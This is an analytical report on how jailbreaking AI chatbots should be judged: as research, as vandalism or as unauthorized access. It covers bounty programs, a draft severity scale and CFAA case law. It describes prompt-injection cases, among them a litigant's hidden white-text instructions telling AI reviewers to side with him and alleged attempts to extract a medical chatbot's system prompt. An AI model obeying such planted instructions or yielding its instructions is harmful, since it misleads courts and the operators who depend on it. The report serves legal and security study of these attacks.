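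HackerOne says its text follows recommendations from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on how outsiders should report flaws in AI. The text covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, which older safe harbors usually left out. It also addresses the complaint about sole discretion, since under its terms a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common practice in security research.

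HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor, which covers ordinary software, by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't expand the list of systems that researchers may test, so a company could display the badge and still leave its main model off the list. A company also can't authorize tests on systems it doesn't own or control. A shop whose chatbot runs on OpenAI's model could invite people to test the chatbot, but it probably couldn't permit them to attack the underlying model.

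The technical safe harbor is still mostly a proposal. The commitments HackerOne lists concern lawsuits and terms of service but don't include a promise to keep a researcher's account open.

Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the public bounty terms it posted there in May 2026 contain its own safe harbor, which applies to people who have acted in good faith "in our sole determination". Longpre and colleagues criticized this arrangement in 2024. Anthropic's terms also exclude jailbreaks, which is one reason the company has separate channels for them.

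| Anthropic channel | What it accepts | Pay for jailbreaks | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code; finders of jailbreaks are to use a separate email address | None promised | No disclosure of a vulnerability until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Bounties for universal jailbreaks | Broad bypasses in high-risk fields such as chemical and biological weapons | Up to $15,000 in the 2024 round | Non-disclosure agreement |
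| Fable 5 program | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of one model | None mentioned at launch | Publication once the finder and the company agree on timing |

The bounties for universal jailbreaks come closest to paid research. In the 2024 round, Anthropic gave early access to safeguards it had not yet deployed, but only to people it had invited. In a later round, it again asked for attacks on classifiers that the public could not yet use. A company learns most from such tests while it can still change the product easily. But the bounties don't help someone who stumbles on a jailbreak in a released model, particularly one that produces hate speech or reveals private information and has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. That person can report it by email instead.

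OpenAI's Bio Bug Bounty asks for universal jailbreaks that defeat a set of biological safety questions, and it requires a non-disclosure agreement. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside testers. OpenAI vets the applicants, commissions the work and decides who does it, and some members contribute only five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped researchers get into its programs.

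In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a program that gives vetted security professionals its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Fewer defenders now need a jailbreak to do their ordinary work, but the program does little for people who want to find out whether the safeguards on the public version hold.

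### Scoring a jailbreak

Companies also need a way to decide which reports are urgent. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack. A single prompt that works on the first or second try scores high, and a technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
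- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

The following month Anthropic turned these into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from 0 (none) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scores on the four criteria add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level, for instance if there is no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0 without further scoring.

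In one invented case, a customer gets a furniture shop's chatbot to call the shop's owner a crook. In another, a researcher finds a single technique that makes a model write working attacks on many kinds of hospital software. The technique usually works on the first try, and the attacks are good enough to speed up experts' work. The researcher may tell only the developer or post the technique online.

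| Criterion | Insult | Broad bypass, reported in confidence | Same bypass, posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 (the maximum) | 4 (the maximum) |
| Breadth | Not needed | High | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | High | High |
| Discoverability | Not needed | 0 | Maximum |
| Severity | 0 | Serious | At least as serious, with a higher total |

The insult scores 0 even if the trick works on every chatbot, because an attacker gains nothing from a rude sentence about furniture. The hospital technique's score depends partly on whether its finder publishes it, since publication raises its discoverability score from the bottom of the scale to the top. Companies therefore have a good reason to ask for secrecy about the most dangerous jailbreaks, but almost no reason to ask for it about harmless ones.

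The scale covers only cybersecurity, so a bypass that helped someone make a biological weapon would need a different scale. It also measures how useful a jailbreak is to attackers, not how much the public needs to know about it. Southen's finding about plagiarism would get a 0, although Longpre and colleagues count it as the kind of research they want to protect.

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model also has an interest in low scores. Anthropic called the Amazon bypass minor when a higher rating would have been very inconvenient, because the government had restricted the model over that bypass. Anthropic did support the rating by testing weaker models, all of which reproduced the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. The rule against lowering a level helps a little, but someone still has to choose the four scores.

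### Silence and neglected reports

Critics say the reporting channels buy researchers' silence. Anthropic's public bounty terms forbid finders from revealing even that a vulnerability exists until the company gives written permission. It is unclear whether this also applies to jailbreaks sent to the separate email address. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

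A short silence is easy to justify because publishing before a fix helps attackers. But Anthropic's terms set no end date for the silence, so it lasts longer if the company is slow to answer. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic's disclosure deadline for serious software bugs will drop to 30 days in 2027, because AI makes it more likely that other people will find the same flaw. If that is true of software bugs, it is probably true of jailbreaks too, so an open-ended wait would protect users less than it seems to.

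Another complaint is that companies ignore the jailbreaks reported to them. Lior Rokach and Michael Fire, of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, found a universal jailbreak that worked on several leading chatbots and reported it to the companies. They described the responses as "often inadequate", according to Tech.co's *Study* (2025), and many of the models were still vulnerable seven months after the discovery.

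Reporting a jailbreak through a neutral coordinator can get a better response. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which calls the first jailbreak "Inception". Several vendors gave CERT/CC statements, and CERT/CC recorded that they had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak.

In December 2026 iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item with the byline "newsbot", relayed a researcher's claim that a jailbreak called Inception still worked on Claude with the original prompts. The researcher said that Anthropic had marked the report as resolved and had not replied to later messages. This is one person's allegation from a weak source, but anyone with the prompts could check it.

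Such cases may have causes other than neglect. Nobody knows how to patch the underlying weakness, so a company may block one version of an attack in good faith and then see it return in different words or in a new model. But a company that can't fix a flaw can still reply to the person who reported it. And if an old jailbreak works again word for word, the company has probably failed to keep testing for it.

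These complaints weaken the claim that reporting a jailbreak leads to a fix, but the people who report jailbreaks may still be doing research. If anything, the complaints strengthen the case for deadlines and for coordinators who can follow up with a company that doesn't reply.

### Calling it research afterwards

A harder problem for the research view is that anyone can claim to be a researcher after being caught. Someone who spent a week getting a model to write malicious software can then say they were testing its defenses.

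Longpre and colleagues propose basing protection on people's conduct rather than their identity, and they accept that this conduct will often be judged afterwards. Researchers would have to be able to justify their actions, in court if necessary. Calling the work "research" would not protect someone who broke the rules of engagement, so they argue that malicious users would be no better off than they are now.

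HackerOne recommends that a safe harbor apply by default, including to work someone did before submitting a report or accepting any terms. This is fair to people who find a flaw by accident. It also means that an honest researcher may have no prior permission to show, so their case has to rest on evidence of how they behaved.

Motive is a poor test of whether jailbreaking is security research. Anthropic's terms require a tester's "sole purpose" to be finding and reporting a flaw, and the US Justice Department's definition of good faith is similarly strict. Yet most of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed were curious or having fun. Plenty of good research begins that way, and a company has no practical way to tell whether a tester also enjoyed the work. Four features of a person's conduct are easier to check.

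A security researcher tests only what is needed to answer a question about a particular safeguard, on systems the company has opened to testing. If the company has no testing program, the researcher can at least stay within their own account and data. Jailbreaking one's own chat session can meet this standard, but using a stolen password can't.

Anthropic asks testers to exploit a flaw no further than necessary to prove it exists. With jailbreaks, this conflicts with the severity scale, because testers have to try a technique on many dangerous requests to show that it is broad. A careful tester stops once the pattern is clear and doesn't keep or pass on the harmful details. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI about a chemical weapon, for example, contained redacted evidence. A tester who continues until they have complete instructions has collected more than the company needs to see.

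Notes made during testing, with dates, prompts and results, let the company reproduce the problem. They are also the best answer to the suspicion that a person thought of research only after getting caught, because a test plan written before the first attempt is hard to fake later. Records of failed attempts also help because they show what the safeguards stopped.

**Reporting.** The researcher tells the company promptly, with enough detail for someone there to repeat the test. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it to each one separately. If a company doesn't reply, the researcher can try a coordinator such as CERT/CC before deciding whether to publish. Anthropic's bounty terms require the report to be unconditional. A researcher who demands money for the details, or threatens to release them irresponsibly, loses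 the safe harbor even if the flaw is real.

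## The case that jailbreaking is vandalism

Vandalism usually means damaging or defacing someone else's property without permission. A jailbreak doesn't obviously damage anything, because the model is unchanged afterward and the next customer gets the same assistant. Anyone who calls jailbreaking vandalism therefore has to say what it harms.

Calling an act vandalism can also end discussion too early. Lim (2020), in *Vandalizing Tainted Commemorations*, observes that people often think the label is enough to dismiss both the act and its political message. They assume that vandals are ignorant or antisocial, hide out of cowardice, and represent only themselves.

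### A billboard, a website and a chat window

Repainting a billboard changes a physical object, and everyone who passes sees the new version until the owner pays for another poster. Someone who defaces a website changes files on another person's server, as hackers did in 1996 when they replaced "Justice" with "Injustice" on the US Department of Justice's site. Every visitor sees the change until the staff restore the page, and they also have to work out how the intruder got in.

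A jailbreak changes only the text of one conversation, which at first only the user sees. A screenshot may reach millions of people on social media, but the company's other customers still see the ordinary chat window, so there is no visible damage to repair. So far this is closer to scribbling on one's own copy of an advertisement and posting a photograph of it than to defacing a billboard.

The company may still have to pay to stop other people from doing the same thing. DPD switched off part of its chat service, and Anthropic trained a new classifier after the Amazon report. Jailbreakers can reply that a company would have had to fix a dangerous flaw anyway, so the person who exposed it should not be blamed for the full cost. That reply is good for dangerous flaws but weaker for insults, since a company has little need to block rude poems until people start asking for them.

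The comparison also changes when an assistant can take actions as well as talk. The lawyers Bush and Gray (2026) warn in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that hidden instructions can lead an AI agent to disclose confidential data or take unauthorized actions. If a user talked a shop's assistant into canceling other customers' orders, the damage would remain after the session ended.

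### Costs to people who did not choose them

The best argument for calling jailbreaking vandalism is that much of the harm falls on other people. The Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville had not built its chatbot or the underlying model. Even if the joke was on ChatGPT, the screenshots showed the dealer's name, and customers who saw them may have trusted the dealer less. But the dealer isn't quite a bystander, because it chose to offer the chatbot to customers and hoped to benefit from it.

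Other users have a stronger complaint. A programmer who loses an afternoon to a filter that an AI company tightened because of someone else's jailbreak has done nothing wrong. Users may also lose privacy, because a company has to keep past conversations to search them for abuse, and frequent jailbreaks give it a reason to keep more of them for longer. The company may have other reasons to keep them, though, so it is hard to say how much of the loss is due to jailbreakers.

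Jailbreaking can do its most serious harm to people who may never use a chatbot. Someone may develop a technique to get a violent scene for a novel, then post the technique for others to enjoy. If it also works on other kinds of requests, a stranger can use it to get help with an attack. The stranger is mainly to blame, but the person who posted the technique could have foreseen the misuse. Nobody can reuse a billboard altered to make a joke about vodka to hurt people, so it carries no comparable risk.

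Small acts can also add up, as littering does. Almost anyone who pestered the Watsonville dealer's chatbot could truthfully say that their own attempt made no difference, but together they gave Fullpath a reason to take the chatbot off the site.

These harms vary too much between jailbreaks to support one verdict on all of them. A user who jailbreaks a private session and tells nobody causes almost none of them, unless the answer helps the user do harm. Publishing a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks could cause all of them.

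### Himma's argument against political hacking

A jailbreaker might admit to causing problems but reply that protest often inconveniences people. In his mid-2000s essay *Hacking as Politically Motivated Digital Civil Disobedience*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma explains why that reply is often inadequate. The essay is about hacktivism, which he defines as unauthorized digital intrusion for a political purpose. His moral argument can apply to other kinds of rule-breaking, whether or not a jailbreak is legally an intrusion.

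Himma starts by distinguishing speech from conduct, and classes civil disobedience as mainly conduct. Someone speaking about politics normally tries to change only what the audience believes. Conduct affects people in other ways, so the right to free speech protects it less, even when the person means to express something.

Jailbreaks are hard to classify as speech or conduct because they consist entirely of words. Typing one is closer to conduct, since the user is operating software rather than trying to persuade anyone. Posting a screenshot of the result is ordinary speech, and posting a working method is partly speech and partly conduct.

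Himma then sets out what counts in favor of an act of civil disobedience in a legitimate democracy:

- The people who did it acted openly, from proper motives, and accept responsibility.
- Reasonable people in the community take their position seriously.
- They have thought-out reasons for both the position and the act.
- Innocent third parties suffer no significant harm.
- The act is likely to advance public debate.

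Himma treats the conditions about responsibility and harm as necessary. The civil rights sit-ins at segregated lunch counters meet all five conditions. Himma thinks the anarchists who broke shop windows during the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle meet none of them. Replacing one large window cost an innocent shop owner more than $10,000.

Himma argues that when hackers shut down a commercial website, the business passes its losses on to customers through higher prices or to employees through layoffs. Consumers also end up paying to protect computers against further attacks. Defacing a page usually does much less harm, and Himma thinks the "Injustice" prank caused little more than embarrassment. Getting DPD's chatbot to swear is comparable to defacing a page. Publishing a method for getting an AI assistant to help with weapons would fail the condition against harming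 innocent parties, however good the publisher's motives were.

**Anonymity.** Himma compares two people who deface the same billboard in protest, one in front of fifteen police officers and the other secretly. Only the second looks like a vandal. Claiming responsibility under a group's name is not enough. MilwOrm took credit for putting an anti-nuclear message on about 300 websites but did not identify its members. Eugene Kashpureff, who diverted internet traffic to protest the policy on domain names, used his own name and went to jail. Beauchamp and White do well by this standard because they spoke to reporters under their own names. A person who posts jailbreaks under a pseudonym, or opens a new account after a ban to continue, does badly.

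Himma writes that an attack that shuts down Amazon's website might be a protest, or it might be revenge by someone the company had fired. Most jailbreaks are at least as hard to interpret, and the surveys of jailbreakers suggest that many have no message. Himma calls curiosity benign but does not count it as a political motive. The DPD chatbot's poem had an obvious target, although Beauchamp gave his wider reasons only later. Himma wants people to have their reasons ready before they act, but this matters most when they are about to seriously harm others, and one rude poem does little harm.

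Part of Himma's argument applies poorly to chatbots. He thinks lawbreakers in a democracy usually take a larger say than they are entitled to, because everyone had an equal voice in making the law, but users don't vote on a chatbot's usage policy. They can often switch to another company, though a customer with a missing parcel has to deal with the courier that lost it. Breaking a company's terms therefore needs less justification than breaking a democratic law, but harm to bystanders matters equally in both cases.

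Himma also rejects the defense that break-ins improve security, arguing that public-spirited hackers could attack each other's systems or work for a software company. Jailbreakers have a similar option, since they can download some models and test them at home. But they would learn little that way about classifiers that run only on a company's servers.

Himma does not condemn every act of hacktivism, and Bellaby has since proposed an ethical framework for judging from the circumstances whether a political hack is justified.

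### Hidden instructions in a court filing

Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer, tried to influence a decision by hiding instructions to AI systems in his filings. His lawsuit alleged privacy violations and discrimination. He used tiny white text that a person would not see but software could read to instruct any AI system reviewing the document to agree with him and treat an earlier ruling against him as a mistake. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) dates the filings to between July 24 and August 3, 2026.

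The court found the text because two of the filings had odd white spaces. Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. ordered Elliott to explain. Elliott then hid more messages, including a greeting on the morning of the hearing and a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants video.

Elliott said the instructions were an audit to find out whether the court was using AI to read filings, and that the later messages were jokes. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes his argument that the instruction could do no harm, because nothing would happen if the court had no AI reviewer, and the audit would expose the reviewer if it had one. But an audit didn't require telling the software to take Elliott's side. He could have asked it to include a harmless word in its summary. An AI reviewer that followed his instruction without disclosing it would have favored him without revealing that the court used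 AI.

Spader did not believe the explanation. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that the hidden text influenced no ruling, because nobody at the court reviews filings with AI, but Spader considered the attempt itself wrong. On August 6 he barred Elliott from filing electronically. Elliott must now file on paper and in person, but the case can continue. Bush and Gray think this is the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. In May, a Brazilian tribunal had fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their claim for a similar attempt.

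The attempt might have failed even if the court had used AI. When 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, it ruled against him. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them.

The case gives some support to people who condemn jailbreaking, because the judge accepted neither the claim of an audit nor the claim of a joke as an excuse. However, Elliott's conduct differs morally from the DPD prank. Elliott's text had to stay hidden to work, and it could have harmed an opponent who could not answer an argument they didn't know about. Spader compared it to a private message to a judge, and to an automated agent secretly contacting a juror. Beauchamp's screenshots had no effect until people saw them. DPD knew exactly what its chatbot had written and could respond in public, and nobody lost a case because of it.

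Secrecy matters more here than the technical method. People who publicly tell suspected propaganda bots to write a cupcake recipe also use prompt injection, but everyone in the thread can read the instruction. A jailbreaker who crops the prompts out of a screenshot is closer to Elliott's side of the line, because the audience then judges the company on false evidence.

### Philosophers who defend some vandalism

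Some philosophers accept the label of vandalism and argue that vandalism can be right. Ten-Herng Lai (*Political vandalism as counter-speech*) and Chong-Ming Lim write about monuments that honor people responsible for injustice.

Lai compares a statue of an oppressor to the remark that "even George could win," which implies that George is a poor player. If nobody objects, the conversation goes on as though everyone agreed. A listener can prevent this by asking, "What do you mean, 'even'?" Lai argues that the statue similarly implies that the victims matter less, since honoring the oppressor makes sense only if they do. The state displays the statue in a prominent place, with its authority and in the name of all its citizens. Paint on the statue is an objection that every viewer will see.

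One of Lai's examples is very close to détournement. During Australia's 2017 postal survey on same-sex marriage, someone in Canberra changed graffiti reading "VOTE NO!" to "VOTE NOW" by turning the exclamation mark into a W.

Lai defends vandalism where official action has failed and milder methods would not stop the harm. Lai says protesters should choose the less destructive option if it works equally well. They do not have to give their names or accept punishment, because Lai thinks that would add another obstacle for people already fighting an injustice. Lai also thinks citizens sometimes have a duty to vandalize, though the prospect of great personal sacrifice can override it.

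Lim is more cautious, requiring that the damage convey a message about the monument itself. The vandal should publicly admit to the damage and explain it, and people from the group that the monument insults should support it, ideally after the vandal consults them. Other methods must have no reasonable chance of success, and enough of the monument must survive for people to see what the vandal is rejecting. Lim leaves open whether vandals must also submit to punishment, and warns that the conclusions don't automatically extend to other objects or to private commemorations.

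A company's chatbot meets some of these conditions easily and others hardly at all.

| Condition | Monument to an oppressor | Company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| It already conveys a demeaning message | Yes, by honoring the oppressor | Only if it does so without a jailbreak |
| It has the state's authority and speaks for citizens | Yes, if the state displays it | No, unless a public body runs it |
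| Milder methods have failed | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The original audience sees the objection | Yes, until someone cleans it off | No, other users see the ordinary chatbot |
| The vandal takes public responsibility | Possible | Possible |
| The people it demeans support the act | Possible | Possible |
| The object survives | Yes, if the damage is limited | Yes |

The first condition rules out a common kind of jailbreak. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing racist abuse is not objecting to a message the company was already sending, because the abuse did not exist until the user asked for it. If the chatbot demeans people without a jailbreak, a screenshot of its ordinary answers is better evidence, and getting it breaks no safeguard.

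A government chatbot would be a closer match. Suppose a benefits office installed an assistant that treated every claimant as a suspected cheat, and the office ignored complaints for a year. Its answers would carry the state's authority, and claimants could not switch to another provider. A jailbreak that made the assistant treat the minister in charge with the same suspicion might qualify as counter-speech, especially if claimants' groups supported it.

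Even then, the jailbreak would be weak counter-speech by Lai's standard. A jailbreak disappears with the session, so it does little damage but also can't answer the original message where people encounter it. The next claimant would open the same chat window and meet the same suspicion, with no sign that anyone had objected.

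## Whether a jailbreak is unauthorized access

Himma was writing about people who break into computers for political reasons, and could assume they had no permission. Whether someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has permission is disputed. In the United States, the legal answer depends mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute Congress passed in 1986. Violating the Act is a crime that can lead to prison, and companies can also sue under it. A user who only breaks a chatbot's terms of service risks a closed account or a claim for breach of contract.

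### What the Act forbids

The part of the Act most likely to cover a jailbreak makes it a crime to obtain information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected, including the servers that run a chatbot.

A person acts without authorization if they had no right to use the computer at all. A person exceeds authorized access if they were allowed to use the computer but obtained or altered information in it that they weren't entitled to obtain or alter. Most jailbreakers fit the second description better, if they fit either, because the company has invited them to use its chatbot.

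A separate part of the Act covers damage, which it defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't cause such damage, because the model still works as before for other customers, but tricking an AI agent into deleting other people's files would.

A company that wants to sue usually has to show that the violation cost it at least $5,000 within a year. A business can easily meet this threshold because the Act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, and a few days of work by a few engineers can cost that much.

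AI researchers were worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act before ChatGPT existed. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Siva Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert examined the legal risk to people who attack commercial machine-learning systems to expose their weaknesses. Such attacks include copying a model by sending it many queries and working out whether a particular person's data was used in training. The risk depended on where a case was brought, because the appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorized access. The four researchers expected the Supreme Court to adopt a narrow reading in a pending case, and thought this would be good for security.

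### Gates that are up or down

*Van Buren v. United States* concerned Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia whose job let him search a database of license plates. In return for money, he looked up a plate for an acquaintance who was cooperating with the FBI. The search broke his department's rules, and a jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2021 by six votes to three. The majority held that people exceed authorized access when they go into parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so his corrupt reason for using it didn't matter. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or part of it. The majority also worried that if breaking a rule about use were enough to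 violate the Act, it would be a crime to read the news on a work computer or use a pseudonym on Facebook.

A chatbot's usage policy is largely a list of forbidden uses. On this reasoning, a user who is allowed to use the chat window and asks for something on the list is in much the same position as Van Buren. The company may have a good complaint against them, but not for unauthorized access.

However, the majority said in a footnote that they did not need to decide whether only technology can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. If a contract can, a company might try to write terms putting part of its service off limits to jailbreakers. The terms would still have to identify a part of the computer, because banning a purpose would not be enough. The Court also had no reason to consider how effective a technological gate must be, or whether a model's trained tendency to refuse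 could count as one.

A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied *Van Buren* to websites in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The data company hiQ was collecting information from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block it. The court thought that access "without authorization" probably did not apply to pages that anyone with a browser can open. Because no permission is needed to view such pages, the owner's objection doesn't make a visit unauthorized.

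The court was deciding only whether hiQ could carry on while the lawsuit continued, and courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow its ruling. Although hiQ had won the argument about access, the trial judge later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

It also isn't obvious how *hiQ* applies to a chatbot. LinkedIn showed the profiles to everyone, whereas a chatbot's operator lets everyone use the chat window but tries to withhold the system prompt and certain kinds of answers. Public access to the chat window doesn't settle whether the withheld material is open to the public too.

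### Kilovaty's argument that it is

The law professor Ido Kilovaty thinks a jailbreak is unauthorized access. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty 2024) uses the term "prompt injection" for prompts that users design to get around content restrictions, which this report calls jailbreaks.

Kilovaty reads *Van Buren* as making unauthorized access depend on whether code stops a person from reaching something. On this account, every generative AI system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content. A user who knowingly gets past those restrictions is doing the same kind of thing as a hacker who gets past a login screen or exploits a flaw in a program, so Kilovaty argues that the law should treat the jailbreak as access without authorization.

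Kilovaty supports this by comparing jailbreaks to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form. The legal scholar Orin Kerr describes SQL injection as unauthorized and illegal. A jailbreak also uses an ordinary text field to make software do something its code normally prevents, and Kilovaty sees no good reason to treat the two differently.

The Act also requires that the person obtain information. Kilovaty thinks it makes little difference that a chatbot generates its answer on request while a database retrieves something it already holds, because in both cases the user ends up with information from a protected computer.

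The wording of a prompt can be evidence of intent. In Kilovaty's example, researchers asked a model for a social media post encouraging drunk driving, and it refused. They then added a string of letters and symbols designed to manipulate the model, and it wrote the post. Nobody types such a string by accident, but intent would be harder to prove for the many jailbreaks written in plain English. Kilovaty accepts that ordinary users may sometimes manipulate a model without meaning to.

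Kilovaty's later article *Hacking Generative AI* (2025) proposes ways to separate serious manipulation from trivial cases, so that prosecutors would pursue only a limited set of harmful and dangerous cases. It describes the offense as exceeding authorized access, while the 2024 essay described it as access without authorization. The newer description fits a chatbot's customers better, but it makes the case harder to prove because it requires that the person obtain information "in the computer" that they weren't entitled to.

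### The argument that it isn't

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, 2024) examines the legality of different types of prompt injection separately. This is sensible, because an argument that applies to someone who steals records through a company's AI agent may not apply to someone who gets a chatbot to swear.

The main difficulty for Kilovaty is the claim that there is a gate. The 2024 essay describes a chatbot's restrictions as "hard-coded", but most refusals come from training, which makes a refusal likely without adding any check that a request must pass. The jailbreaker's message goes to the same model, by the same route, as everyone else's. The comparison with SQL injection also fails here. A database holds other people's records in a place the attacker isn't allowed to reach, but a language model has no internal boundary between instructions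 and other text, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out.

Anthropic offers one model in two versions, the restricted Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5. An outsider who logged in to Mythos 5 with an approved partner's password would be entering a system that was closed to them. A customer who jailbreaks Fable 5 may get similar answers, but is still using a service that Anthropic opened to them.

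Classifiers more plausibly count as a gate than trained refusals do, because they are separate from the model and a user who disguises a request to get past one has defeated something built to stop them. But a classifier only controls which answers come out, and getting past it does not give the user access to a file or folder.

It is also unclear whether a newly written answer was ever "in the computer". A model can write instructions for stealing a car even if no document containing them existed before the user asked. Kilovaty is right that the user obtains information either way. But the definition of exceeding authorized access requires the user to obtain information in the computer that was off limits, and it is a stretch to apply that to text the computer had not yet produced.

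Kilovaty discusses another objection from Kerr, who argues that getting past a piece of code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not just a "speed bump". Kilovaty admits that this test is hard to apply to AI, and the wide gap that FAR.AI found between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 illustrates the difficulty. If legality depends on a barrier's strength, the same prompt could be legal on one company's chatbot and a crime on another's, and users couldn't know which until they tried it.

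Kilovaty suggests that courts may need a new approach to authorization that looks more at the user's state of mind and at what the model produced. This makes moral sense, since malicious code does more harm than an offensive poem. But the Act takes account of how much information is worth, not how dangerous it is. Kilovaty notes that a hacker who obtains information worth more than $5,000 is likely to face a felony charge rather than a misdemeanor. That threshold works tolerably well for customer records but badly for bomb recipes, which may have no market price.

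So if a refusal is a gate, it is a gate for everyone. Someone who gets a delivery company's chatbot to swear has bypassed it just as someone who gets malicious code has, and would have to rely on prosecutors to treat the two cases differently. This is close to the result that the majority in *Van Buren* wanted to avoid. For text that a chatbot generates on request, the narrower reading fits both the Act and the case better. Under that reading, however, someone who jailbreaks a model for help with an attack may not violate the Act by doing so, and prosecutors would have to charge the attack itself or find another statute.

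### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. In 2025 it sued three competitors, accusing them of using prompt injection to get at its secrets. The litigation gave the courts a chance to decide part of the question of whether a jailbreak is unauthorized access.

OpenEvidence filed the first lawsuit in federal court in Massachusetts in February, against Pathway Medical, a Canadian company, and its co-founder Louis Mullie. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), the public could ask the chatbot two questions a week and got a version trained on less data. Healthcare providers got the full version free and without limits, but had to register with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number assigned by the US government.

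OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie registered in September 2024 with the National Provider Identifier of a medical professional in Florida. In November, he allegedly sent a taunt and dozens of messages meant to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, many of them disguised as medical questions. In December, OpenEvidence demanded by letter that Pathway stop. It said that Pathway then accessed the platform again, and that investigating and blocking the accounts cost well over $5,000.

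The complaint compares legitimate testing of a rival's chatbot to a soda company buying a competitor's drink and tasting it, and prompt injection to sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe. This treats the two things Mullie allegedly did as one. Registering with someone else's number does resemble sneaking in, but asking the chatbot for its instructions is more like asking the person at the counter for the recipe, perhaps with a misleading story, and hoping they are careless enough to hand it over.

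In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Pathway Medical described the episode as a single 15-minute chat by a licensed Canadian doctor who used his real name and email address. He had no NPI because Canadian doctors don't get them. Pathway also said that OpenEvidence's own staff had used false or placeholder NPIs to try Pathway's product.

Relying first on *hiQ*, Pathway argued that the CFAA did not apply because OpenEvidence's site was open to anyone without a password at the time. This argument is good against a claim about the public version, but weaker against the allegation that Mullie used a false credential to get the full version, which OpenEvidence said it reserved for healthcare providers. *hiQ* also does not bind a court in Massachusetts.

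Pathway next argued that it had obtained nothing. OpenEvidence described attempts to get the system prompt but quoted none of the chatbot's replies. Pathway said the chatbot had replied, in varying words, that the question was outside its scope. OpenEvidence could only say that it believed Pathway had obtained some or all of the prompt.

How much this helps Pathway depends on the kind of violation. If Mullie was entitled to use the chatbot but went too far, OpenEvidence would have to show that he obtained something off limits, and a refusal wouldn't count. If the false NPI meant that he had no right to use the chatbot at all, any medical answer he received could count, because the Act covers "information" and doesn't require it to be secret. Attempting a violation is also a crime under the Act, so someone who fails to extract a system prompt could still be prosecuted.

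Pathway also disputed the $5,000. It argued that the Act is about harm to computer systems, such as crashes and deleted data, and that the cost of blocking a competitor doesn't count. *Van Buren* gives this some support, since the majority said that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files. But investigating an intruder and shutting them out sounds a lot like responding to an offense. If those costs count, almost any company that reacts to a jailbreak will be able to claim $5,000.

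No judge decided between these arguments, because Doximity, a telehealth company, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence had already sued Doximity in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew its case against Pathway in October but kept the right to refile it, and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity.

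OpenEvidence had also sued Veracity Health in June, accusing it of violating the terms of service to get into the product and take information. In a letter filed on October 31, OpenEvidence's lawyers told a California court that the companies had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). That left only the case against Doximity.

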